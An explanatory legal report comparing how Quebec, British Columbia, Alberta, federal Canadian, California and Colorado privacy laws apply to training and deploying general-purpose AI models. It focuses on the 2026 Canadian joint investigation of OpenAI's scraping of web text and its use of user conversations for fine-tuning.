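# How state and provincial privacy laws regulate general-purpose AI

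## Which laws are involved and where personal information enters a model

Privacy statutes limit what organisations may do with information about people. In Canada, Parliament and the provinces of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have passed such statutes for businesses. In the United States, where Congress had passed no general equivalent, California enacted one in 2018, and StateScoop reported that a wave of state privacy laws followed. Legislators drafted most of these laws without chatbots in mind, but the laws still apply to general-purpose models. These are AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that can do many tasks and were not built for one kind of decision.

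Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable of these models. They train on text about millions of people who have never dealt with them, store what their users type, and sell access to other firms, some of which use the model to help decide who gets a job or a loan. Privacy law could bind the developer at all of these points, or it could fall mainly on the firms that buy access. Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said in a May 2026 news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) that current privacy laws apply to AI, although updated ones would help.

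### What a privacy law does

Each statute starts from a definition of personal information, which some US states call personal data. Under Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), information is personal if it concerns a human being and can identify them, "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters for training text because a post that omits its author's name but gives a job title, a town and an illness may still identify one person. *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with the other Canadian ones. The federal statute (PIPEDA) and Alberta's (PIPA-AB) cover "information about an identifiable individual". British Columbia's (PIPA-BC) uses the same phrase but excludes contact information and work product.

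California and Colorado also cover information that a business could reasonably link to a person, but both exclude "publicly available" information, which they define broadly. The Canadian exceptions for public information are much narrower, so the same web page about a person can be covered in Quebec but not in Colorado.

The Canadian statutes require an organisation to get a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them, unless an exception applies. Consent is express when the person states it outright, implied when the circumstances show it, and deemed when a statute presumes it under set conditions. Under Quebec's Act, for example, someone who provides information after the company has explained its purposes is deemed to consent to those purposes. The company must ask again before using the information for an unrelated purpose, and consent must then be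 express if the information is sensitive, such as medical or biometric details. In California and Colorado, a business can usually collect and use personal information after giving notice, and the individual may then object to particular uses, such as sale. However, Colorado requires consent for sensitive data.

Consent alone does not make a use of personal information lawful in Canada, because regulators also examine the purpose. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), which reports on an inquiry into ChatGPT by four Canadian regulators, sets out the tests. In Alberta and British Columbia, the purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The federal Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC) weighs how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need,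 whether the practice meets that need, whether a less invasive method would work as well at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. In Quebec, the company must prove that its purpose is serious and legitimate and that it collects only what the purpose requires.

Individuals also have rights over their information. In Quebec, anyone may ask a company to confirm that it holds information about them, to provide a copy and to correct errors. The company has 30 days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. California and Colorado add a right to deletion. These requests are fairly simple to handle when the company keeps a customer file under the person's name, but much harder when the information has been used to train a model.

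Privacy statutes distinguish a company that decides why and how to use personal information from one that processes it on the first company's behalf. Colorado's terms for the two are "controller" and "processor", and California's are "business" and "service provider". In Quebec, a company may pass information to a contractor without consent, but only under a written contract that limits the contractor to using it for the job and bars the contractor from keeping it afterwards.

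AI regulation also distinguishes developers, who build a model or system, from deployers, who use one in their own products or decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies this distinction to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), its term for systems that make or shape decisions about people. The bill defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who deploys covered technology, and a developer as anyone who makes or sells it, supplies a component intended for it, or alters another system so substantially that it becomes covered.

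Whether a company develops or deploys a model does not determine whether it decides how personal information is used or processes it on another's behalf. An employer might screen job applications with a model that it reaches through the developer's application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. The employer is then the deployer and decides how to use the applicants' information, while the developer processes it on the employer's behalf. When the same developer gathers web pages for training, it is not acting for a customer and decides for itself how to use the information. When it runs its own chatbot, it is both developer and deployer.

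### Three kinds of statute

Quebec's private-sector privacy law was the first in Canada. It has been in force since 1994, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), and a 2021 reform, Law 25, rewrote much of it. The province's regulator is the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI). British Columbia and Alberta each have an Information and Privacy Commissioner. The OPC enforces the federal law, PIPEDA, which applies to commercial activity in provinces without a substantially similar law and to transfers of information across provincial or national borders.

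A developer in San Francisco with users in Vancouver can therefore come under both federal and provincial law. OpenAI disputed this in the joint investigation, arguing that PIPA-BC, by its own terms, does not apply where the federal Act does. British Columbia's commissioner replied that a federal order exempts activity within the province from PIPEDA, so the two statutes work together and neither displaces the other. The commissioner could also cite a 2026 ruling by the province's Court of Appeal, which confirmed the commissioner's jurisdiction in an earlier joint investigation of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. The three provincial regulators can issue binding orders, while the OPC can only make recommendations.

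The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume. It has its own regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), whose latest regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Updates to the CCPA Regulations* (2026), CalPrivacy's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) covers software that works on people's personal information and takes the place of a human decision-maker, either entirely or in substance. The regulations impose duties on businesses that use ADMT for a "significant decision" about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. During the drafting, Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged restraint, and the agency removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from the text, so the duties depend on how a business uses the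 software, regardless of its type.

This report uses Colorado to represent the states with general consumer privacy laws. The Colorado Privacy Act gives residents rights over their personal data and lets them opt out of some profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. Colorado also has a separate law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI Act that had never taken effect. The ADMT law uses the Privacy Act's definition of personal data but also protects employees and job applicants, whom the Privacy Act largely excludes (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

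### Five steps in the life of a model

The joint investigation produced a detailed public account of how a frontier developer handles personal information. The account covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, and it relies largely on OpenAI's written answers and interviews with its staff because the company refused to let the investigators examine its systems. Despite these limits, the sequence it describes can still help identify where the law applies.

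Building a model starts with collecting data. OpenAI told the regulators that the vast majority of its training data comes from publicly accessible internet sources. It gets this material from organisations that have already gathered it, such as the non-profit Common Crawl, or by scraping (automatically collecting content from web pages) with its own crawler, GPTBot. It also licenses material from publishers and other third parties, keeps users' conversations with ChatGPT, and has human trainers write examples. OpenAI called the personal information in this data incidental. The regulators disagreed, finding that the company collects significant amounts of it, though they accepted that personal information is not its only target. The legal question is whether a company may collect information about people from other sources without asking them. In Quebec, a company must collect personal information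 from the person concerned unless that person agrees to another source, the law authorises one, or one of a few narrow conditions holds.

In pre-training, the developer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values that encode how tokens relate to one another, until the model predicts the next token well. This produces no file on any individual, though a model can reproduce some of what it trained on. Pre-training raises the legal questions of whether training is a permitted use of information that people published for other reasons, and whether the company still holds that information afterward. The CAI considers that OpenAI "continues to hold and use" information about Quebec residents to support GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could refer to the stored datasets, the weights or both. OpenAI said that it now masks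 details identifying private individuals before pre-training, but that removing all personal information would be neither feasible nor desirable because a model has to learn how such details fit into a sentence.

Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Human trainers write ideal answers for the model to imitate and rank its responses from best to worst, and the developer updates the weights accordingly. Some of the training material comes from users' conversations, which may include anything from a draft contract to a description of symptoms. OpenAI excludes the data of business and API customers by default, but individual users have to opt out. This raises the legal question of whether a company may use what someone typed to get an answer to improve its product. In Quebec, using personal information for a new purpose requires consent unless an exception applies. The most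 obvious exception is for a purpose with a "direct and relevant connection" to the original one. Quebec also requires a company whose product has privacy settings to set them to the highest level of confidentiality by default.

A model's output may include true or false statements about a named person. The model generates text token by token, often choosing the statistically likeliest continuation, without checking the result against a record. This raises the questions of whether such a statement discloses personal information and whether the company is responsible for its accuracy. OpenAI argued that the Canadian statutes do not apply to outputs that people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators answered that this exemption protects individuals, and that a company running a commercial service cannot rely on it. Quebec's duty of accuracy applies only when a company uses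 the information to make a decision about the person.

In the last step, a deployer such as a bank, landlord or employer uses a model's answer in a decision about someone. The deployer holds most of the relevant facts, and the developer may not know that the decision took place. The joint investigation did not cover this step, because the regulators excluded the applications of OpenAI's API customers from its scope. The legal questions are whether the model played a large enough part in the decision for the statute to apply and, if so, who owes the person notice, an explanation or a human review. Quebec's threshold is exclusively automated processing, California's is the replacement or substantial replacement of human judgment, and Colorado's is material influence on the outcome.

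### The laws compared

Most of Quebec's provisions in the table, including those on consent and automated decisions, took their present form on 22 September 2023, according to Fasken's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector annotated*. The newest duties in the United States begin on 1 January 2027. California's apply from that date to businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025), and Colorado's 2026 law applies to decisions made on or after the same date. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) says Colorado's start date depends on the attorney general finishing the required rules, but the statute's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

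| Law and regulator | Collection | Pre-training | Fine-tuning on conversations | Output | Use in a decision | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's Private Sector Act (CAI) | Serious and legitimate reason; necessary information only; from the person, unless they consent or an exception applies | Original purposes only, unless the person consents or an exception applies | Notice of purposes; most confidential settings by default; consent for unrelated purposes | Consent or an exception for disclosure; correction; in some cases an end to dissemination | Notice; reasons on request; a chance to put one's case to a staff member | In force 1994; main amendments 22 September 2023 |
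| PIPA-BC and PIPA-AB (each province's commissioner) | Consent or an exception; reasonable purpose | Same | Same | Consent or an exception for disclosure; reasonable efforts at accuracy; access and correction | General rules only | In force 2004 |
| PIPEDA (OPC) | Consent or an exception; appropriate purpose | Same | Same | Same as the provincial PIPAs | General rules only | Full effect 2004 |
| CCPA (CalPrivacy and the state attorney general) | Notice; public information exempt | Risk assessment if the data will train ADMT for significant decisions, or certain recognition systems | Use consistent with the notice | Access and correction; deletion of data collected from the consumer | Notice before use; opt-out, with exceptions; access to information about the ADMT | Statute 2020; risk assessments 1 January 2026; ADMT duties 1 January 2027 |
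| Colorado Privacy Act (attorney general and district attorneys) | Notice; necessary data only; consent for sensitive data; public information exempt | Consent for incompatible reuse | Same | Access, correction and deletion | Opt-out from profiling behind decisions with significant effects | 1 July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2026 ADMT law (attorney general) | No duty | Developer describes categories of training data to deployers, as far as known | Same | No separate duty | Notice; explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome; correction; human review where commercially reasonable | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

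## Training on personal information scraped from the web

A developer that scrapes the web collects what people have written about themselves and others, usually without asking the writers or their subjects. Four Canadian privacy regulators spent three years examining whether OpenAI could lawfully do this. They agreed on the facts but reached different outcomes, mainly because their statutes define consent differently. California and Colorado exclude much of the same text from their privacy laws.

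### The joint investigation

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OPC opened an investigation into a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed the complainant's personal information without consent. In May it closed that file and joined the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta in a wider investigation. They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, but noted that their findings could be relevant to any model built in a similar way.

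The regulators had OpenAI's own account and the results of tests they ran on ChatGPT in a federal laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI had not given them access to its systems, so their findings about what the training data contained are inferences from what the company told them about the data's sources. OpenAI answered their preliminary report in September 2025 by describing new safeguards. It had retired both models by the time the final report came out on 6 May 2026.

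According to OpenAI figures reported by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners, text from publicly accessible web pages made up more than 99% of the pre-training data, or trillions of words, and licensed datasets supplied the rest. Common Crawl, one of the archives OpenAI used, holds over 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years, though OpenAI said it used only a selection. The company excluded pages behind logins, pirated material, adult sites and, from GPT-4 onwards, sites that compile personal details about individuals. It did not screen out social media or sites aimed at children, and the regulators thought it likely that discussion forums were also included. Website owners could block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, only after its launch in August 2023, when the company had already collected most of the text for both models.

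The regulators concluded from this that the datasets "necessarily included" sensitive information, such as medical and financial details, religious and political beliefs, and information about children. Some of it came from someone other than the person it described.

### A legitimate purpose and an overbroad collection

OpenAI failed the separate tests of purpose and consent, for different reasons.

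All four regulators accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose. The CAI, which gave the longest explanation, accepted OpenAI's argument that a model needs examples of personal details in context, partly so that it can recognise and refuse requests for private information.

The regulators then found that OpenAI had collected more personal information than it needed. They said the collection raised the risk that private details would appear in answers or leak in a breach, and that people would lose control over what they had posted. Data from forums and social media also raised the risk of inaccuracy, since much of what people write there about others is opinion. OpenAI replied that its processing was not intrusive because the datasets were not indexed by person, training converted text to numbers, and the company was not building profiles of anyone. It also argued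 that no less invasive method could produce a highly capable model, citing a September 2025 Google study on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a model. Google's model was about as useful as models trained without the technique roughly five years earlier.

The regulators rejected that argument because OpenAI, in its reply to the preliminary report, described a new tool that masks identifying details before training. They concluded that a less invasive method at comparable cost "would have been available" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This inference is weak because OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes the tool as built with the company's most advanced language models, which did not exist when it trained GPT-3.5. A stronger reason for the finding is that OpenAI could have left out social media and forums without any new technology.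 OpenAI argued that informal exchanges teach a model how people talk, so leaving them out might have made the models worse, but the regulators were entitled to weigh that against the loss of privacy.

OpenAI also argued that no Canadian commissioner had ever ruled against the use of publicly accessible information where the purpose was appropriate. In response, the regulators cited the OPC's 2020 findings on RateMDs, a site where patients review doctors. The OPC had accepted the reviews but objected to the site charging doctors to remove them. The regulators also cited a 2024 ruling against Facebook, in which the Federal Court of Appeal held that a company cannot escape its duties by choosing a business model that makes compliance impossible. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026.

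### Why implied consent failed

OpenAI relied on implied consent for the scraping and did not claim that anyone had expressly agreed to it. It argued that training brought large benefits and needed large amounts of text, that it could not identify and notify the people concerned, and that its privacy policy was public. Anyone who objected could opt out.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators assessed this against their joint guidelines on consent. The guidelines generally require an organisation to get express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use falls outside what people reasonably expect, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. The organisation must also give people a choice about any use that is not integral to the service.

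The scraped text failed on sensitivity, for the reasons already given, and on people's expectations. Much of it predated ChatGPT by years, and the regulators reasoned that nobody could have expected a use they had never heard of. The regulators saw no obvious connection between writing a product review or talking to friends on social media and helping an unrelated company train a model. People might not know that information about them was online if someone else had posted it. Social media users can edit or delete their posts, but they lose that control once a crawler has copied them.

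OpenAI pointed out that people have long accepted crawling by search engines, and cited a 2025 ruling of Alberta's Court of King's Bench in a case about Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from the web for a facial-recognition service. The court had reasoned that someone who posts without using privacy settings expects search engines to find and index the post. The regulators accepted that adults who choose to publish may have lower expectations of privacy, but not that they have none. They also distinguished search engines, which in 2022 led users to existing pages, from ChatGPT, which composed new text that could contain invented claims about a person.

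The regulators found that no particular individual's information was integral to ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to let people choose whether their information was used for training. An opt-out did little for people who did not know about the training.

### "Publicly accessible" and "publicly available"

Canadian privacy statutes let organisations collect some public information without consent, but information on a public web page usually does not qualify. A page that any person or crawler can open is "publicly accessible", but the exemptions in PIPEDA, PIPA-BC and PIPA-AB cover "publicly available" information, which the regulations limit to particular sources. British Columbia's list, for example, includes directories, registries and publications, and the regulators noted that it does not mention social media or search engines. PIPEDA's exemption does not cover social media profiles either. Quebec's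 Private Sector Act exempts information that is public by law, and the CAI held that publishing information on the web does not make it public by law.

Alberta's regulation exempts personal information in a "publication". In the 2025 Clearview AI case, the Court of King's Bench struck out the phrase that followed this word, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", because it conflicted with freedom of expression. "Publication" can now be read in its ordinary sense, which may include an unrestricted post on a website.

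The court left the exemption's other conditions in place. One is that it must be reasonable to assume that the person the information is about provided it. As the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners observed, indiscriminate scraping is likely to pick up posts by third parties and so cannot meet that condition for everything it collects. The ruling therefore helps a developer only with what people publish about themselves. The developer's purpose must also be reasonable.

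An appeal from this ruling was pending when the joint report appeared, as were proceedings in Clearview's British Columbia and Quebec cases. The regulators did not expect any of these cases to change their overall conclusion, because a significant share of OpenAI's data would still fall outside the exemption. But developers need no consent where the exemption applies, so a broad reading of it by higher courts would remove much of the obstacle OpenAI faced in British Columbia and Alberta.

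### The masking filter and the federal outcome

The OPC found that OpenAI had broken PIPEDA, but classed the complaint as "conditionally resolved", mainly because of the masking tool, which OpenAI calls Privacy Filter. The tool scans scraped and licensed text before pre-training and masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers of private individuals so that the model does not learn from them. According to OpenAI, it uses context to tell a private person from a public figure or a fictional character. It would mask a politician's home address, for instance, but leave the office address. The tool may leave an opinion or a medical detail in the text while masking the identifiers that would tie it to someone.

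OpenAI gave the regulators its own test results. On a public benchmark of about 300,000 synthetic text samples, the tool found 98–99% of the personal information, with a false-positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI had first fine-tuned it on a small part of the same benchmark, which tends to inflate scores. In a separate test on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts labelled by professional annotators, it detected 25% more identifiers than the third-party filter OpenAI had used before and produced over 96% fewer false positives.

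These are strong results, but if a training set contained a billion identifiers, a filter that missed 1–2% would leave 10 to 20 million. OpenAI released a public version of the tool on 22 April, two weeks before the joint report, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* reports that this version struggles with text in languages other than English and does not guarantee legally compliant anonymisation. The version OpenAI uses in training may perform differently, but if it also struggles with other languages, French-speaking Quebecers get less protection than other Canadians.

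The OPC used the filter, together with other changes, to revisit each of its reasons for rejecting implied consent:

- **Sensitivity:** the filter significantly reduces the private and sensitive information in training data, and OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for such details.
- **Expectations:** people now know much more about generative AI than in 2022, search engines increasingly include it, and OpenAI promised to explain its training sources to Canadians. The OPC concluded that people are now more likely to expect developers to train on public web pages.
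- **Choice:** people can ask OpenAI to filter their information out of future training, provided that the company can verify that it relates to them.

On this basis the OPC accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models, as long as it keeps these protections in place. The OPC acknowledged that the datasets will probably still include information about private individuals, including some that others posted without their knowledge, but accepted that this may be a small subset. It based its decision on OpenAI's description of the filter and OpenAI's own test results.

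### Why the filter could not satisfy British Columbia and Alberta

PIPEDA does not specify the conditions for implied consent, which left the OPC room to weigh risks and changing expectations. PIPA-BC and PIPA-AB do specify them, and both deem a person to have consented only if they voluntarily provide the information to the organisation for the purpose in question. British Columbia also requires that the purpose be obvious to a reasonable person at the time, and Alberta requires that it be reasonable for a person to volunteer the information.

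Someone who posts on a forum gives information to the forum to take part in a discussion, not to OpenAI or for training. Masking their name afterwards doesn't change that. It also comes too late, because the statutes require consent for collection and OpenAI collects and keeps the raw text before filtering it.

Both statutes also allow consent by notice. The organisation tells people what it intends to do with their information and gives them a reasonable chance to decline. If they do not, it may proceed, provided that this is reasonable given how sensitive the information is. OpenAI had not shown that the people in its data received this notice. It had told the regulators that contacting them directly was impracticable because it could not identify and locate them from the raw text.

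The two provincial offices therefore found the complaint "well-founded and unresolved". They wrote that OpenAI's models are built on scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent". It is uncertain how broadly "cannot" applies, because elsewhere in the report the offices limited their finding to training done the way OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and declined to draw a conclusion about future or unexamined models. Yet their reasons would apply to any company's model that learns from scraped posts.

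Alberta's statute may offer a way around the problem. If a person consents to one organisation disclosing their information to another for a particular purpose, the law deems them to have consented to the second organisation's collection. A forum could therefore ask its members to agree to the disclosure of their posts for AI training. This approach would suit licensing deals with websites better than general crawling.

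### Quebec's conditions

The CAI also found the complaint unresolved on consent, but for different reasons. Under Quebec's Private Sector Act, the outcome depends on where the company got the information and what the person had been told, not on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In the CAI's view, scraping rarely counts as collection from the person concerned, though it might if the page belongs to that person or the site's terms provide for it. Users of a social network generally license the network to publish their posts, so a developer that scrapes it is collecting from a third party, and the rules on consent to third-party collection apply.

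OpenAI argued that the Act's ban on communicating information to others without consent applied to the party disclosing the information, not to OpenAI's collection of it. The CAI replied that whenever one company communicates information, another necessarily collects it.

OpenAI also invoked Quebec's exemption for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that serves to inform the public. Under the test the CAI applied, journalism must aim to inform a community about issues it values, involve some original production, and follow a discipline meant to give an accurate and fair account. The CAI found that ChatGPT met none of these criteria, since it answers individuals' questions by predicting likely words. The CAI accepted that licensed news articles might qualify. It also considered OpenAI's current contracts with data suppliers adequate, but those contracts cover less than 1% of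 the pre-training data.

Unlike its counterparts in the west, the CAI described how scraping could become lawful. It accepted that a reasonable, well-informed person knows that others may use what they publish online for legitimate purposes. It recommended that OpenAI take reasonable measures to ensure that people were clearly told, when they first provided the information, that it would become public and that third parties might use it, in particular to train AI models. It also recommended checking that nobody had posted the information without the person's consent, or a parent's or guardian's consent if the person was under 14. The CAI rejected the presumption that third-party posts are authorised, and advised the company to leave out material when in doubt.

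Few websites would have warned their users about AI training in 2012 or even 2020, so much of the older web would fail the first check unless a developer found another basis for using it. A developer that relies on Common Crawl would also have to work out what thousands of sites told their users at different times.

The other unresolved issue in Quebec is retention. Under the Act, a company must destroy or anonymise personal information once it has fulfilled the purposes for collecting it. OpenAI keeps retired training datasets in a restricted archive as a historical benchmark for scientific research. The OPC thought this could be reasonable for future datasets collected lawfully. The CAI found that the practice did not comply because OpenAI had not specifically told users about it.

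The CAI agreed with the OPC that OpenAI's changes conditionally resolved the complaint with respect to purposes, individual rights and accountability. The CAI made no findings on openness or accuracy because of differences in Quebec's law.

### Disagreement over the result

None of the four offices issued a binding order in the report. OpenAI disagreed with their findings, maintained that it complied with the statutes in most respects, and had disputed that some of the laws applied to it. It nevertheless made several commitments, including a plain-language account of its training sources and quarterly progress reports to the regulators. According to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, a company spokesperson described a "collaborative process with the commissioners" that led to a blog post for Canadian users.

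In their preliminary report, the regulators recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums, and use only personal information for which it had valid consent in future training. OpenAI committed to neither measure. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* justifies the federal outcome by citing a significant reduction in the remaining risk of harm.

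On the day the report came out, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the reasoning in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*. Scassa (2026) called implied consent "a convenient fiction" that in this case comes closer to fantasy. In Scassa's view, the OPC is using it as a substitute for a "legitimate interests" rule, which PIPEDA lacks. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has such a rule, with explicit safeguards for individuals. It lets a company process personal information without consent where the company has a legitimate interest that the individual's interests and rights do not override.

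The OPC's reasoning supports the criticism. It weighed the company's commercial need, the reduction in risk and freedom of expression, which are the kind of factors that belong in a legitimate-interests test. It then called the result consent, even though it accepted that some of those affected do not know their information is online. Scassa aimed the criticism more at the outdated statute than at the OPC, and saw value in a negotiated settlement that probably avoided litigation. Bill C-27, which died before the OpenAI report, would have added a legitimate-interests exception, but Scassa thought the exception would also have fitted this case awkwardly. The federal government has since introduced a new reform bill, C-36.

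### What California and Colorado exclude

In the United States, the question of consent for scraped text often does not arise, because the CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act impose no duties on information that falls within their "publicly available" exclusions.

The CCPA's exclusion is the wider of the two. It covers:

- information lawfully made available from government records;
- information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public;
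- information from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience.

The CCPA separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. Health details and other sensitive information lose their special protection once they are publicly available. The main exception is biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge, which matters more for face recognition than for text.

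Colorado's exclusion covers government records and information that a company has a reasonable basis to believe the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public. It has no equivalent of California's clauses on the media and on other people's disclosures, so what others write about a Colorado resident can remain personal data even on a public web page. Colorado's test resembles the condition that survived the Alberta ruling, since both depend on whether it is reasonable to think that the person published the information themselves.

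Both states' laws still cover private messages and posts limited to a small group, because they are not available to the general public, and stolen records posted online, because they are not lawfully available. In a 2022 opinion, California Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that an inference a business draws about a consumer to build a profile is personal information, even if the underlying facts came from public sources. That reasoning would not apply at the training stage to a developer that trains on public posts without profiling their authors.

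Even where the CCPA applies, it requires less of a scraper than Canadian law does, because adults need not consent in advance. Under CalPrivacy's regulations, a business need not notify consumers at the time of collection if it did not collect the information directly from them and does not sell or share it. Colorado's consent rule for sensitive data is stricter, but the statute's duties do not restrict a company's internal research to develop products or technology. A developer could argue that pre-training is research of this kind, though others could respond that a clause meant for internal research should not cover the main production process of a commercial service.

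### California's training-data disclosure law

California also has a law specifically about training data, Assembly Bill 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in 2024. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that are available to Californians and that came out, or changed substantially, on or after 1 January 2022. Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the dates of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, and how it cleaned or modified the data.

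The developer must also state whether the datasets include personal information. The law uses the CCPA's definition of that term, which excludes public information. A developer could therefore scrape millions of posts in which people describe their own lives without counting any of them as personal information. A large crawl will almost certainly contain some information that the exclusion does not cover, such as leaked records, so "yes" is the safer answer. But that answer gives readers little information, because the law does not require the developer to state how much personal information there is, what kind it is or whom it concerns.

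The law requires the developer to describe what it did, but gives individuals no right to find out whether they are in the data or to refuse to be included. Other statutes determine whether the collection was lawful.

### One post under five laws

Suppose a woman writes on a health forum, under her own name, that she has multiple sclerosis and is worried about losing her job. Anyone can read the post without logging in. A developer's crawler copies the page, and the developer uses it in pre-training.

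If she lives in Quebec, the post is sensitive personal information even though it appears on the web. Because the developer obtained it through the forum, the developer needs evidence that she consented to that communication, and consent for sensitive information must be express. It would help if the forum had clearly told her when she signed up that posts would be public and might be used to train AI models. A general privacy policy that mentioned only public visibility probably would not be enough.

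British Columbia's statute recognises implicit consent only for information that a person gave to the developer for training, and a forum user posted her information for discussion. The developer therefore lacks consent unless it notified her and gave her a chance to decline, or obtained her express agreement. It might argue that a forum is an electronic "publication", but this would be difficult because the commissioner has refused to treat social media as a listed source.

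If she lives in Ontario, where PIPEDA applies, the answer depends on when and how the developer trained its model. Under the findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the developer needed express consent and did not have it. Under the OPC's reasoning on current models, it may rely on implied consent if it masks her name and keeps its other safeguards. Text about her illness and job could still go into the training data without her name.

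If a developer scrapes a post and has a reasonable basis to believe that the person who wrote it made it available to the general public, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) does not treat the post as personal information. The developer therefore does not need that person's consent or have to notify them. The same is true under the Colorado Privacy Act.

Suppose her brother wrote the post without asking her. In Quebec, the developer should not presume that she agreed, and should leave the post out if in doubt. In British Columbia, the case for consent is even weaker, because she provided nothing to anyone on the forum. Under PIPEDA, the OPC accepts implied consent even for some posts like this one, if the filter and other safeguards reduce the risk enough.

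The two American states now treat the post differently. In California, the CCPA still excludes the post if she told her brother about the illness without restricting who else could know, but it may apply if she told him in confidence. In Colorado, the post is personal data about a health condition because she did not make the information public herself, so the developer needs her consent before processing it unless the research clause applies. To comply, the developer would have to distinguish her own post from her brother's, which a crawler that copies both pages in the same way does not do.

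## Training on users' conversations

A developer deals directly with the users of its own chatbot, but not with the people whose forum posts it scrapes. It can tell users what will happen to a conversation before they type anything, choose the default settings, and let anyone refuse. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could not identify or contact the people in its scraped text, but it can identify and contact its account holders. The American exclusions for public information rarely cover private chats, so California's and Colorado's privacy statutes apply to them.

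Only the user has this direct relationship, however. When people ask chatbots about a sister's divorce or a colleague's drinking, the sister and the colleague see no notice and have no settings to change.

### What the Canadian regulators found

The four regulators in the joint investigation objected less to the use of chats than to the scraping. OpenAI used conversations to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the regulators accepted that this made the models' answers more useful and that the benefit was proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners recorded that OpenAI used only a small subset of chats, detached them from users' accounts, ran them through another company's filter to remove certain identifiers, and told its human reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal information. The filter did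 not remove opinions or personal characteristics, which could reveal the ethnicity or health of the user or someone else. The regulators still thought that the measures together reduced the risk enough, and they found this part of the complaint not well-founded.

OpenAI argued that users consented by choosing to type information into ChatGPT after its notices and policies had explained the purposes. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta privacy offices held that OpenAI needed express consent, because some of the information was sensitive and users did not expect their chats to be used for training. New users saw a notice only once, which warned them not to share sensitive information and that their chats might be reviewed and used for training. People using the web version without an account saw it only after receiving an answer to their first prompt, when they might already have shared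 sensitive information. The offices also thought that when ChatGPT came out, many users had little idea what training on their chats involved or that staff might read them.

Because ChatGPT can answer questions without being trained on them, the three offices held that OpenAI had to give users a choice. OpenAI offered an opt-out, but by October 2023 a negligible number of Canadian users had taken it. The offices did not conclude that users were content, and they had good reasons. People who do not know about a practice do not look for a way to stop it. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the offices called a "deceptive design pattern". OpenAI also had a request form that let users opt out and keep their history, but they had to find it. Some people using ChatGPT in a phone's browser without an account had no opt-out setting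 until November 2025.

The OPC then accepted implied consent for future models, as it had for scraped text. It relied on OpenAI's masking filter, which now covers chats too, and on the view that people who use generative AI today are more likely to understand how companies train it. The second reason is weaker. Users expect training on chats partly because developers have done it for years, so a practice that began without valid consent gains some of its legitimacy from becoming common. British Columbia and Alberta made no findings on the new measures because the lack of consent for scraped text left the complaint unresolved regardless.

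### Quebec's rule on default settings

Quebec's regulator, the CAI, was at first more lenient than the others. Quebec's Private Sector Act requires a company that collects information directly from a person to explain its purposes and the person's rights in clear language. The CAI provisionally decided that OpenAI's notices fell short, but later concluded that people who had an account or had downloaded the app had given valid consent, because they had seen a notice that linked to a fuller explanation. It found fault only with the web version used without an account, because the notice there came too late.

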